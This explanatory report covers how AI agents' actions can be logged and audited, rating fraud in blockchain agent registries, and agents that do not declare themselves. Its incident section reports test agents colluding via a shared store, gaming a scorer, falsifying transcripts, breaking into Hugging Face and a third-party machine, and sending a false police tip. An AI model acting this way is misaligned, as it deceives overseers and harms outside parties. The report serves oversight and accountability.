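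For small bookings, a shared log may be more than the parties need. Kühlewind and Birkholz also describe a version in which each agent runs its own store and sends copies of its records to the other agent's store over their existing connection. Each side then holds the other's signed records, with no third company involved. However, the traveller loses the independent clock needed to settle the dispute about noon.

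Such records would help most in longer chains of agents. In Kühlewind and Birkholz's example, a user asks for a cheap flight, the user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, and the agency's agent contacts an airline's agent. The user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. An auditor would compare the records on either side of each handover. If the user's agent asked for the cheapest economy fare and the airline received an order for business class, the auditor can attribute the fault to the agency, even if the agency produces no records. If the airline's records are missing too, the auditor can no longer tell which of the two companies was at fault.

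### Tying a record to a machine

All these records state what some software reported. Sokolov proposes binding each report to evidence about the machine, just as a hotel's attested offer contains a hash of the messages. A security chip signs a statement that covers the action's outcome, a fresh random number from the checker and the chip's measurements, one of which represents the model.

Sokolov tried four cases on a single workstation:

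| Case | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Approved software, fresh random number | Attested |
| A different measurement in the model's place | Contested |
| An old report in answer to a new random number | Expired |
| A forged outcome attached to a genuine report | Rejected |

Each case produced the intended result, but the security chip was a software emulator, the action record was synthetic, and the "model" was a placeholder value, not a measured file. The experiment shows that the components can work together but gives no evidence about a host that attacks real hardware. Sokolov presents it as a feasibility test.

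The more useful contribution may be the vocabulary. Sokolov gives every action two verdicts, one on whether somebody had authorised it and one on the state of the machine. An action that is "authorised" and "contested" has a clean log entry, but the machine was not running what the operator claimed. Without attestation, a counterparty checking the log would find nothing wrong with that action.

Linking an outcome to a machine does not let an auditor reproduce the outcome by rerunning the request. Sokolov notes that reproducing it would require a record of the random generator's state and a fixed set-up for the arithmetic.

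The hash tree adds little storage to such a log. By calculation, a tree over a million entries has about two million hashes, or 64 MB, while the records themselves would take 2 GB at 2 KB each. Hardware signing adds delay. Jin and colleagues measured about 98 milliseconds for each attestation in their guardrail system, so an agent that makes 50 tool calls would lose about five seconds if it attested each one. A single attestation over a checkpoint could cover all 50 records, but the verifier would then learn of a bad machine only when the checkpoint arrived.

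### Logging and auditing at the IETF

Companies can already build most of this, but their records would be incompatible. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF in May for a session on the problem. Kühlewind argued that system logs, tracing tools and authorisation systems each capture one aspect of what happened, and that no common method links a user's intention to the delegations, permissions and actions that followed.

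The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on 6 July, but a "birds of a feather" session on the subject took place in November at IETF 127 in San Francisco. The IETF uses these sessions to find out whether a problem deserves a working group. Flanagan counts this one among the meetings at IETF 127 that dealt with identifying agents.

The IETF agenda set aside 30 of its 90 minutes for open discussion of the scope and draft charter, and ruled out presentations of particular solutions. Kühlewind's overview began with the difference between logging and auditing. In the architecture draft, Kühlewind and Birkholz write that traditional logs typically capture only events such as "payment executed", without clearly linking them to what the user wanted or who approved the payment. They describe auditing as a way for someone else to establish afterwards, without having to trust the agent, whether its actions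 matched the user's intention and the authority in force at the time.

Three speakers presented use cases:

- Jonathan Rosenberg covered end users, the group to which the flight example belongs.
- Warren Kumari covered companies whose agents set up cloud services.
- Nick Steele covered the auditing of audio and text.

The agenda reserved the last 15 minutes for questions to the room and next steps, when participants indicate whether they want a working group. Even with one, common standards would take time. Kühlewind and Birkholz list the work still to do, including formats for all four types of record and a way to pass the shared identifiers between companies. They describe the field names in their examples as placeholders.

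The session also inherited an unsolved conflict between auditing and privacy. The identifier that lets an auditor follow a task across companies also lets those companies track the customer.

### The logging duty in the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be technically capable of automatically recording events throughout their lifetime. The logs must make it possible to identify when a system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, and must support monitoring once the system is in use. The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, whose logs must include the start and end of each use and the identity of the people who verified a match.

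The duty was due to apply from August 2026. The EU has postponed it, and most obligations for high-risk systems now apply from December 2027 (Glassman, 2026, *Agentic AI Governance Doesn't Have to Be Complicated*).

Article 12 will do little for the traveller because it applies to high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness, and booking a hotel room isn't one of them. Even where it applies, it doesn't require a log that reveals tampering or one that a counterparty can check, so a company could comply with a database that its own staff can edit.

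Contracts can require more than the law does. Mayer Brown's *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026) notes that rules such as the AI Act divide duties between an agent's developer and the company that deploys it, and that the developer may be responsible for keeping logs. The law firm advises companies to specify each party's duties in the contract and provide for regular audits of the agents they use. The contract is also the obvious place to require signed records, a shared log and an independent witness.

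## Incident investigations: what the records revealed

People who design logs assume that someone will keep a good record and that an outsider can understand it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, and outside researchers had to use the records to work out what more than a thousand agents had done and why.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

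On 7 July, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a secret string, called a flag, as proof. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its exercises are impossible to solve in the intended way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all used the same store of software packages and found that they could leave each other messages there.

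About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board, and they soon worked out how to compute the flags without solving the exercises. They believed an automated scorer would fail them for this after reading their transcripts, the full records of their runs, with inputs, outputs, tool calls and, where kept, reasoning text. OpenAI had never set up a scorer that read transcripts, so the computed flags would have passed. While looking for ways to understand and fool the scorer, about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They reached its servers on 11 July, and Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

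This account comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and used about $400,000 worth of model time, which OpenAI provided free. They had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files.

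### How complete the records were

For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. These turned out to contain only about 30% of the activity related to the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simpler search for any agent that had touched the message board during the incident, and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. The investigators learned only then that agents had falsified parts of their own records.

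To estimate how much was still missing, Wijk and colleagues compared the two sets of records:

1. They drew 100 messages at random from those posted between 7 and 13 July, leaving out fragments of files.
2. For each message, an AI agent searched every transcript for the moment when somebody wrote it.
3. They counted how many messages they could trace to an exact action, how many only to an agent, and how many to nobody.

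The search found the exact action for 93 messages. It matched six more to agents whose transcripts lacked the action, for example because the transcript broke off early or the agent's machine had reset and lost recent activity. One message had no identifiable author. The investigators concluded that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts recorded a bit over 90% of it.

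By the usual statistical standard, 99 out of 100 is compatible with a true share as low as about 95%, and 93 out of 100 with a true share between 86% and 97%. A separate estimate that resets had wiped 3% to 4% of the agents' activity is consistent with these figures.

The method works because the board and the transcripts were created separately, so comparing them can reveal gaps in either. Kühlewind and Birkholz want the two sides of a booking to keep separate records for the same reason. The method can't detect an agent that never posted anything, or messages that agents exchanged elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that this board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages in the package store, a figure the investigators found plausible but did not check carefully.

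The board itself could also have changed before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because agents had by then gained administrator access to the system that stored it. The investigators saw agents try and fail to delete messages. They think it unlikely that anybody succeeded, but they can't rule it out. If a witness had countersigned the board's earlier states, the investigators could have checked whether it had changed.

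The transcripts also lacked a time for each action. The investigators took some times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock, and estimated the rest from the actions in between. When they hid a known time and estimated it this way, the typical error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of about 139,000 estimates were within five minutes. The worst was off by about nine hours. That is precise enough to describe the course of an attack that lasted days, but a hotel and a traveller arguing over whether a cancellation arrived before noon would need a time recorded when the cancellation arrived.

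### Entries that the agents falsified

Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, and they found no agent that had managed to change an earlier entry in its transcript. Their count is probably too low, because their scan missed several cases that they found in other ways. A thorough falsification might leave no trace in the transcript.

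Hash chains and witnesses would not have helped here, since they protect an entry only once it is written. If software within the agent's reach writes the entry, the agent may be able to influence its contents, even if the operator is honest. NIST's principle that a system should record an agent's actions where the agent can't alter them addresses this problem.

In the cases the investigators saw, agents wanted to alter their transcripts because they expected a scorer to judge them by them. At least 20% of the agents in the dataset expressed a clear interest in altering theirs. A hotel that gave better terms to agents with clean-looking transcripts would create the same incentive, so it would need transcripts from a source the agents couldn't access.

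### Too much for people to read

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (word fragments). A person reading at an ordinary pace would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens, and more than 30 working years to read all 1,300 transcripts if each were only that long. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, which searched for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or attacking Hugging Face. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators couldn't read all of that either, and say they didn't have time to read much of the output from several searches.

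The AI readers made mistakes that took a while to catch. One left out a large amount of data when preparing an early chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors, although the inquiry would have been impossible in the time available without AI.

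The investigators also suspect that the summaries were biased, because GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and labelled the change as harmless diagnostics. The summary did not make clear that the label was deceptive. The investigators worry that such summaries made the agents look better intentioned, and perhaps more impressive, than they were.

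GPT-5.6 Sol also had a conflict of interest, because about 5% of the agents in the incident ran on it. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but are not confident that they would have caught any. They also thought that reading about collusion might make the model more inclined to collude, a reasonable fear given how readily Vaid's agents copied cheats they had seen. Using another company's model would have avoided the conflict of interest, but OpenAI would have had to let that model read confidential transcripts.

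Some findings depend on the AI readers much less than others. When an AI reader traces a message to an action, a person can look up that action and confirm it in minutes. Judgements about what agents wanted are harder to confirm and change with the definition used. Earlier estimates of interest in tampering, which used looser criteria and counted some other ways of tampering with the scorer, were around 50% rather than 20%. The coverage estimate is therefore firmer than the account of motives, although AI did most of the work for both.

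The cost matters for ordinary disputes. The inquiry spent about 300 dollars on model time per transcript, which is most of what the traveller's hotel room cost. A transcript of one booking would be far shorter and cheaper to analyse, but both sides would have to agree on whose AI reads it.

### What the reasoning text added

The agents' reasoning text, in which the model works through a problem before acting, suggested that they were mainly interested in the scorer. A log of actions alone would have shown them downloading private datasets from Hugging Face, which looks like an attempt to steal answers. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and it was the main motive of about 60. Roughly 30 were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' transcripts. An AI reader assigned these labels, and Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check them closely.

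The reasoning text also showed that agents often knew they were exceeding their instructions. One noted that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, then continued because the task was impossible and other agents were doing it. Across all the transcripts, between three and six agents considered telling a human about the misconduct, but none did. Only the reasoning text revealed this, because a log of actions doesn't record a decision not to report something.

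The agents' reasoning text was probably candid because they didn't expect it to be used against them. They worked hard to alter the record of their actions, but a search for agents trying to manipulate their own reasoning text found none. The investigators aren't sure why. One possible reason is that OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their reasoning, so the models may not have learned to write it with a reader in mind. If customers began to demand reasoning text as proof of good intentions, and developers trained agents to satisfy them, the text would lose much of its value as evidence.

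An agent's reasoning needs careful reading even when it is candid, because an important thought may appear only briefly. In January 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an uninvolved third party's machine during a hacking exercise that had been connected to the internet by mistake. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports that the model considered that its target might be an unrelated third party in only 1% of its blocks of reasoning, all around one point in the run. When Anthropic questioned the model afterwards, it answered 79% of the time that the target had been built for the exercise and 21% of the time that it was a real machine included in the exercise. It never suggested an unrelated third party, so anyone who had only questioned the model would have concluded that it had never considered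 the possibility.

The OpenAI investigators couldn't make the same comparison. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal model that OpenAI had since deactivated and encrypted, so the investigators couldn't question it. Neither inquiry measured how often reasoning text leaves out the real cause of an action. Measuring that would take experiments in which the researchers already know the cause.

Outsiders also see little of this text. OpenAI limited the public report to thirty raw excerpts, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators paraphrased other excerpts and marked the passages whose meaning they were unsure of.

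### Whether agents checked who was writing

Anyone on the message board could post under any name. For most of the incident, the agents acted on messages, including assignments, without proof of who had sent them. One agent, which called itself PHASEONE plus a number that OpenAI redacted, sent hundreds of assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it.

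Wijk and colleagues had nearly complete transcripts, so they could trace almost any message to its author. They found that a name usually belonged to one agent throughout. The agents themselves had no transcripts, and on 13 July one of them accidentally posted under another's name, which set off an unwanted reaction. Another agent pointed out that anyone could be impersonating anyone. Agents then began publishing public keys and signing messages, as in the digital signature scheme described earlier. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and signed 429 messages.

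Some agents verified the signatures, but at least one considered verifying a signed message, apparently acted on it without doing so, and then reported that it had acted on signed authority. In such a case, an unchecked signature is worse than none because it gives a message authority that nobody has confirmed. Even a valid signature showed only that the sender held the same key as whoever had first claimed the name, because the agents had no certificate authority to tie a key to anything else.

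The agents were better at checking technical claims. When one agent announced that it had found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, another reproduced the result before hundreds more joined in. An agent that can test a method doesn't need to know who reported it. Agents couldn't test their belief about the scorer so easily, and hundreds of them spent days trying to get around a check that did not exist.

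### A false tip to the police

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described a quieter set of incidents caused by the company's agents. They fall into four groups: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and using link-shortening services to avoid limits on a tool. Anthropic says the impact was minimal and that it notified each US government agency involved.

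The best-documented case began at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but did not prohibit submitting forms. The tip was written as if by someone who remembered seeing a person "matching the description", but the page described no suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

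The police and Anthropic each had only part of the record. The police had the tip, marked as spam, with nothing to show that software had written it. Anthropic had a transcript that showed which model wrote the tip and during what task. From the transcript, Anthropic judged that Claude was producing example content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone. The police objected to fabricated information that appeared to come from a person who knew something about a homicide. These views are compatible, since a transcript can help establish an agent's intent but doesn't change what the recipient received.

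If the web request had carried a signature of the kind that Web Bot Auth is developing, the police site could have identified at once that a bot had sent the form and whose bot it was. The site could then have rejected the tip or contacted Anthropic. Without a signature, the police learned this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October.

### Who noticed, and how late

| Event | How it came to light or ended | Delay |
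|---|---|---|
| Agents gain administrator access to OpenAI's package store, 26 June | Their traffic caused an outage on 4 July, and OpenAI began a security investigation the next day | 9 days |
| Agents break into Hugging Face, 11 July | Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July | 2 days |
| Claude models attack real systems during hacking exercises, from April | Anthropic began reviewing transcripts on 23 July | About 3 months for the earliest |
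| Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into a third party's machine, January | Anthropic found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR | About 7 months |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends the false police tip, 18 July | Anthropic found it on 28 September during an internal review | 72 days, and 81 until the police knew |

The most conspicuous events, such as an outage and hundreds of agents inside a company's servers, were discovered fastest. A single submitted form was harder to spot because it looked like any other visit. In the less conspicuous cases, the records that could show what had happened belonged to the company whose agent had misbehaved, and nobody found out until that company searched them. Early detection did not always prevent a recurrence. OpenAI wiped the package store on 6 July, and by the evening of 8 July its next batch of agents had started a new message board there.

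Searches can also miss incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company's July search, which relied on AI agents, covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set from runs with internet access, including the one from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those without finding another case as serious. The police tip discovered 19 days later does not contradict that result, because Anthropic ranks the tip well below the break-ins. But a search for serious incidents provides little evidence about minor ones, which may matter a great deal to whoever receives a false tip.

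Requests from outsiders uncovered more than the first searches did. Anthropic found the January break-in because it was preparing files for METR, and OpenAI assembled a fuller set of transcripts because the investigators showed that the earlier set was incomplete.

It also helps when someone other than the developer runs the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recounts that the UK's AI Security Institute found Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of the institute's hacking test. The institute published its findings in August, and Anthropic's assessment followed in October.

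After Anthropic's disclosures, the White House required AI companies to notify it of security incidents and correct them, according to an Axios report cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). A strict notification deadline could have shortened the nine days between Anthropic's discovery of the tip and its call to the police, but not the 72 days before the discovery.

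### Investigations by consent

The outside investigators saw only what OpenAI agreed to show them. OpenAI set the dates the inquiry covered, which excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure. The inquiry also did not cover the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They saw only one transcript for the days before 6 July and relied on OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical step. They also acknowledge considering the risk that a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and say they stand by their conclusions.

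These conditions affect some findings much more than others. A company that controls access can hide misconduct but has little reason to invent it, so the evidence that agents cooperated, falsified entries and ignored the limits of their task is strong. The evidence that agents did not do other things, such as rewrite old entries or deceive people on a large scale, is weaker because it depends on complete records and reliable searches. These few cases also can't show how often agents behave this way, because they include only incidents that somebody caught, and most happened in tests without the safeguards used in released products.

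Wider access would strengthen the negative findings. METR's agreement with Anthropic initially runs for eight weeks. According to Anthropic, it covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. By contrast, a hotel disputing a booking would have only its own records and whatever the other company chose to send, unless a contract or a court gave it more.

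## Field measurements: agent registries, ratings and declared identities

Before a first booking, a hotel and a traveller have no record of each other, but each can consult other people's experience, usually through ratings. Since January 2026, public registries have let anyone list an agent and rate other people's agents, and several research teams have counted what they contain. Most websites that agents visit don't use these registries. The evidence about agents on those websites is thinner and comes largely from the companies that run the sites.

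### How ratings are meant to work between strangers

Suppose a hotel earns 60 dollars from an honest booking and 380 dollars from taking the payment and providing no room. Cheating earns it 320 dollars more, but if the bad rating then loses the hotel six later honest bookings, it gives up 360 dollars and would have done better to be honest. This works even if the cheated traveller never returns, because later guests read the rating and book elsewhere.

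This only works if the hotel has to keep its name and expects to stay in business, unlike the sellers in Lei and colleagues' market near the end of the game. The ratings must also come from people who dealt with the hotel. A marketplace that handles the payments has a record of who bought what and can reject reviews from anyone else. An open registry has no such check, so an attacker can create many fake identities (a Sybil attack) and use them to ruin a rival's score as easily as to raise its own.

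### The three registries of ERC-8004

ERC-8004 is a standard for listing and rating agents on a blockchain, a public record that many independent computers keep jointly so that no single company controls it. People use a blockchain through wallets, accounts that a private key controls, and pay a small fee for each entry. The standard defines three registries:

- The **identity registry** gives each agent a number and a link to a registration file, which describes the agent and lists its services. The owner can sell the identity, so a buyer could acquire a good record that somebody else earned.
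- The **reputation registry** holds ratings. Any wallet can rate any agent, except that an agent's owner and authorised operators can't rate it. A rating is a number with up to two labels that the reviewer makes up. Reviewers can withdraw a rating, but it stays visible.
- The **validation registry** is meant to hold independent checks of an agent's work, such as attestations or proofs of computation.

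Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every entry in the first two registries on three blockchains, from their launch in late January and early February to 13 May. They found no working validation registry on any of these blockchains.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No link to a registration file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
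| Valid file and at least one declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Of 173,473 registered agents, about 12,000 (7%) had a valid file that declared a service. This count includes agents whether or not anything answers at the service's address, although the paper's abstract describes the services as live. The share of working agents is probably lower than 7%.

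An empty registration isn't necessarily fraudulent. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created 15,607 agents in bulk, and some platforms register identities and then hand them out to users. But the number of registrations is a poor measure of the number of agents. On BNB Smart Chain, where most files are valid, most agents have the same one-sentence description of a "multi-chain trading agent".

### How the researchers flagged reviewers

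Xiong and colleagues grouped wallets by tracing who first funded them. Someone has to send a new wallet some of the blockchain's own currency before it can pay fees. If wallet A was the first to fund B, and B was the first to fund C, the researchers put B and C in one group. They also grouped wallets on different blockchains that had the same first funder. They excluded wallets first funded by a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain, because they regarded such programs as shared infrastructure.

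This rule can flag honest reviewers. A cryptocurrency exchange usually pays withdrawals from a few ordinary wallets, so strangers who use the same exchange may share a first funder. Customers of a platform that gives each new user a few cents for fees may also share one. The rule can also miss a cheat who funds every wallet from a different source.

In the largest groups, though, somebody was almost certainly coordinating the reviewers. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 linked wallets wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of all the ratings there, and 73% of those were exactly 70. On Base, 80 wallets each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of them never did anything again. The funding rule would have missed these 80 because a contract funded them, but the researchers traced the contract to one operator.

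Coordinated reviewers don't always inflate scores, either. On Ethereum, removing the flagged ratings lowered the median score by 11 points among agents that still had ratings, as one would expect if the flagged reviewers had been inflating scores. The same step raised the median by 9 points on BNB Smart Chain and changed it by only 0.2 on Base. This rule would also not distinguish a Sybil attack from a company that automatically scores thousands of agents from several wallets. The flagged percentages are therefore good evidence that most reviewers were not independent, but weaker evidence that they were trying to deceive anyone.

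The most worrying pattern is on Ethereum, where flagged reviewers had rated 81% of the rated agents that had a valid file and a service. Customers are most likely to choose these agents.

### Four conditions for a trustworthy score

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that an average score must meet before anyone can rely on it, and found that the registry meets none of them.

**The ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale.** Reviewers choose their own labels and scales. Among 19 Ethereum ratings labelled "review", half were 4 or lower and a quarter were 86 or higher, apparently because some reviewers scored out of 5 and others out of 100. On Base, 764 values exceeded 100, and 730 of those were revenue figures. An agent that averaged revenue figures with ordinary ratings would treat $1,600 of revenue as a score of 1,600 out of 100.

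A rating system must not let a few dishonest inputs move the score at will. The contract accepts any number up to 10^38, positive or negative. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, so a single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average down to zero.

**Each rating must reflect a real interaction.** Between 98.7% and 100% of ratings, depending on the blockchain, had neither a payment reference nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the kind of digital-dollar payment that agents typically use. The rest could still have paid in another way, used a free service or rated from a second wallet. The ratings therefore lack evidence of a real interaction, though some may still be genuine.

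**Manipulating a score must cost more than it can earn.** Among agents on Base with payments the researchers could trace, the median had received 70 cents in total, about 259 times the median fee for one rating. This comparison uses an agent's revenue rather than the profit from cheating, and it omits payments made through escrow. With so little money at stake, few people can have lost much by trusting these scores so far.

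The standard contains a warning against averaging everyone's ratings, and its averaging function requires the caller to list which reviewers to include. A hotel that already knew which reviewers to trust could use the registry safely. The standard relies on others to build services that rate the reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues found that these don't exist yet.

### The price of a false reputation

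Suppose a fraudulent hotel's agent has ten honest ratings averaging 40 out of 100. If its owner adds 90 false ratings of 100 each, the average rises to (10 × 40 + 90 × 100) / 100 = 94.

Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation at 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.27 cents on Base. These are the fees for a single rating, because the median agent needs only one more top rating to reach an average of 90. This hotel needs 90 ratings, which would cost 4.95 dollars on Ethereum, 38 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 24 cents on Base. Setting up 90 wallets would add a little, but the owner could use just one, since the registry doesn't limit repeat ratings from the same wallet. One reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times.

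If the scale has no limit, the owner can submit a single rating of 634 instead of 90 ratings and pay the fee for only one entry. The average is then (400 + 634) / 11 = 94.

### Testing the repairs against the same attack

Xiong and colleagues recommend six changes to the standard but did not build or test them. One, a common test of whether an agent is active, would hide empty registrations but wouldn't affect this attack. By calculation, four of the others would change it as follows:

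| Repair | What the attacker needs for an average of 94 or more | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Limit ratings to 0–100 | 90 top ratings | 24 cents to 4.95 dollars |
| Also use the median instead of the mean | 11 top ratings | 3 to 61 cents |
| Also require a payment for each rating | 90 purchases from the attacker's own agent | The payments come back, so mainly fees |
| Count each funder's wallets as one reviewer | 90 wallets with separate funders | Depends on how hard it is to hide the link |

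Using the median makes this attack worse, because the middle rating is 100 once the owner has added 11 false ratings to the ten honest ones. Ignoring the top and bottom tenth of 100 ratings would also fail, because it could discard every honest one. The median would help when false ratings are a minority, because one extreme value can't move it far.

**Payment for each rating.** The usual payment method is x402, a protocol that lets software pay for a web request with digital dollars. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 11.64 million such payments on Base in 30 days, averaging 5.5 cents. Ninety payments of that size total 4.95 dollars, and a fraudulent owner would be paying that to itself. Larger purchases make false ratings more expensive only if somebody else keeps part of the money. Ninety false bookings at 380 dollars, paid by card at the standard rate of 2.9%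 plus 30 cents, would cost the owner about 1,019 dollars in fees.

Proof of payment is a much better defence against malicious bad ratings, because the attacker has to pay the victim. If a hotel has ten ratings averaging 90, a rival would need 13 ratings of zero to lower the average to 40. At one room per rating, the rival would have to pay the hotel 4,940 dollars.

Existing ratings give a less encouraging result. On Base, 770 ratings claimed a payment, and flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of them, the same share as for ratings without any evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the claim is worthless because nobody verifies it. But their appendix reports that 669 ratings carried a payment code that matched a real payment, nearly all of them into one platform's escrow account, so most of the claims were probably true. Either linked wallets made real payments, or the funding rule flagged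 ordinary customers of that platform.

**One reviewer per funder.** If a single wallet funded all 90 false reviewers, they would count as one, and the average would be (400 + 100) / 11, or about 45. This defeats the simplest form of the attack. However, if the ten honest guests had all bought their currency at one exchange, they would also count as one, and the average would be 70. Grouping reviewers by verified identity would avoid that mistake but require every reviewer to prove who they are.

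Reviewers could put down a deposit on each rating and lose it if somebody successfully disputes the rating, so gaining more influence would put more money at risk. At 10 dollars per rating, the attacker would risk 900 dollars. Somebody would have to judge the disputes, and it is much easier to prove that a room doesn't exist than that a guest was insincere about the service.

No single fix is enough. A fixed scale, a verified payment with a fee that can't be recovered, and a limit per funder would work much better together, since each covers a gap in the others.

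### Whether other measurements agree

*From Agent Identity to Agent Economy* (Mafrur and Khusumanegara, 2026) studied only the first 10,000 agents registered on Ethereum, using data from *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026). Just 67 of these agents declared a service, and 628 had any ratings. Ten wallets owned 51% of the agents. One reviewer wrote 645 of the 980 ratings, and only 18 agents had ratings from more than one reviewer.

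Both studies found that most registrations are unused and that a few wallets account for most of the activity. The share of agents with a service is 0.7% here and 3% in the larger study of Ethereum. The likely reason for the difference is that more than 13,000 agents registered on Ethereum's launch day, so the first 10,000 probably all registered that day. The two results aren't fully independent, because one study's agents are a subset of the other's.

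On coordination, the studies measured different things. Mafrur and Khusumanegara measured how concentrated the ratings were but didn't check whether wallets were linked. Concentrated ratings can come from one busy reviewer using one name, which is not a Sybil attack, but a score that depends on that reviewer is still fragile.

*The Web4 Agent Economy* has the latest and broadest count, with 386,665 agents and 527,270 ratings on 26 blockchains in August 2026. BNB Smart Chain had 62% of the agents but 2% of the ratings, and Base had 11% of the agents and 79% of the ratings. These figures can't be combined with the May ones to show growth, because the August study lists 11,705 ratings on BNB Smart Chain, compared with 29,444 in May, and the registry never deletes a rating. The August team took its totals from a public interface to the registries, while Xiong and colleagues read the blockchains'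 own records.

*Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, an analysis on an Ethereum research forum, found that ratings between agents were rare and that nearly all the activity came from ordinary wallets. Some of the reviewers using those wallets may also have been agents, since programs can use ordinary wallets too.

### Agents that don't say what they are

When an agent visits an ordinary website, the site receives an internet address and a user-agent string, a line of text that names the visitor's browser or program. The visitor's own software writes this string, so it can be false. An agent can pose as a normal browser to get around a ban, and a program that harvests data can use the name of an agent that the site allows. Signed requests of the kind that Web Bot Auth is developing would let a site detect the false agent name, but not an agent that poses as a browser and doesn't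 sign its requests.

Amazon's disputes with two companies show that some prominent agents do not declare themselves. One of the companies is Perplexity, an AI search company whose browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop for the user. According to National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*, Perplexity decided not to send a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 and won an order against Comet in March 2026.

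A US federal appeals court overturned the order on 4 August. Comet runs on the customer's computer and sends its requests from there, so the court held that the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's site. It called the agent "a tool, not a person", according to Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard?* (2026). The court left the ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Under the ruling, two anti-hacking laws give sites little power over an agent that works through the customer's browser, but sites can still enforce their terms of service and block agents by technical means.

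The second dispute is about Muse, Meta's personal agent. Amazon blocked it in September 2026, partly because it doesn't identify itself while browsing, according to Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*. Muse users then saw a warning about unauthorised agents, so Amazon could recognise at least some Muse visits without being told. Amazon says its own agent for shopping on other sites identifies itself and lets brands opt out, and Meta says Muse asks for confirmation before sensitive actions, as Digital Trends reported in *Amazon just kicked Meta's AI shopper out of the digital mall*. The two companies have competing shopping agents, so neither is a neutral source.

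These cases don't show how common undeclared agents are, and neither do the companies' own counts. Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights* reports that Uber handled 320 million trips and deliveries in the week of Halloween, of which agents accounted for 500 food orders and four rides. United has detected relatively few bookings by agents. These figures are minimums because a company can only count the agents it recognises, and an assistant working in a customer's own browser may look like the customer.

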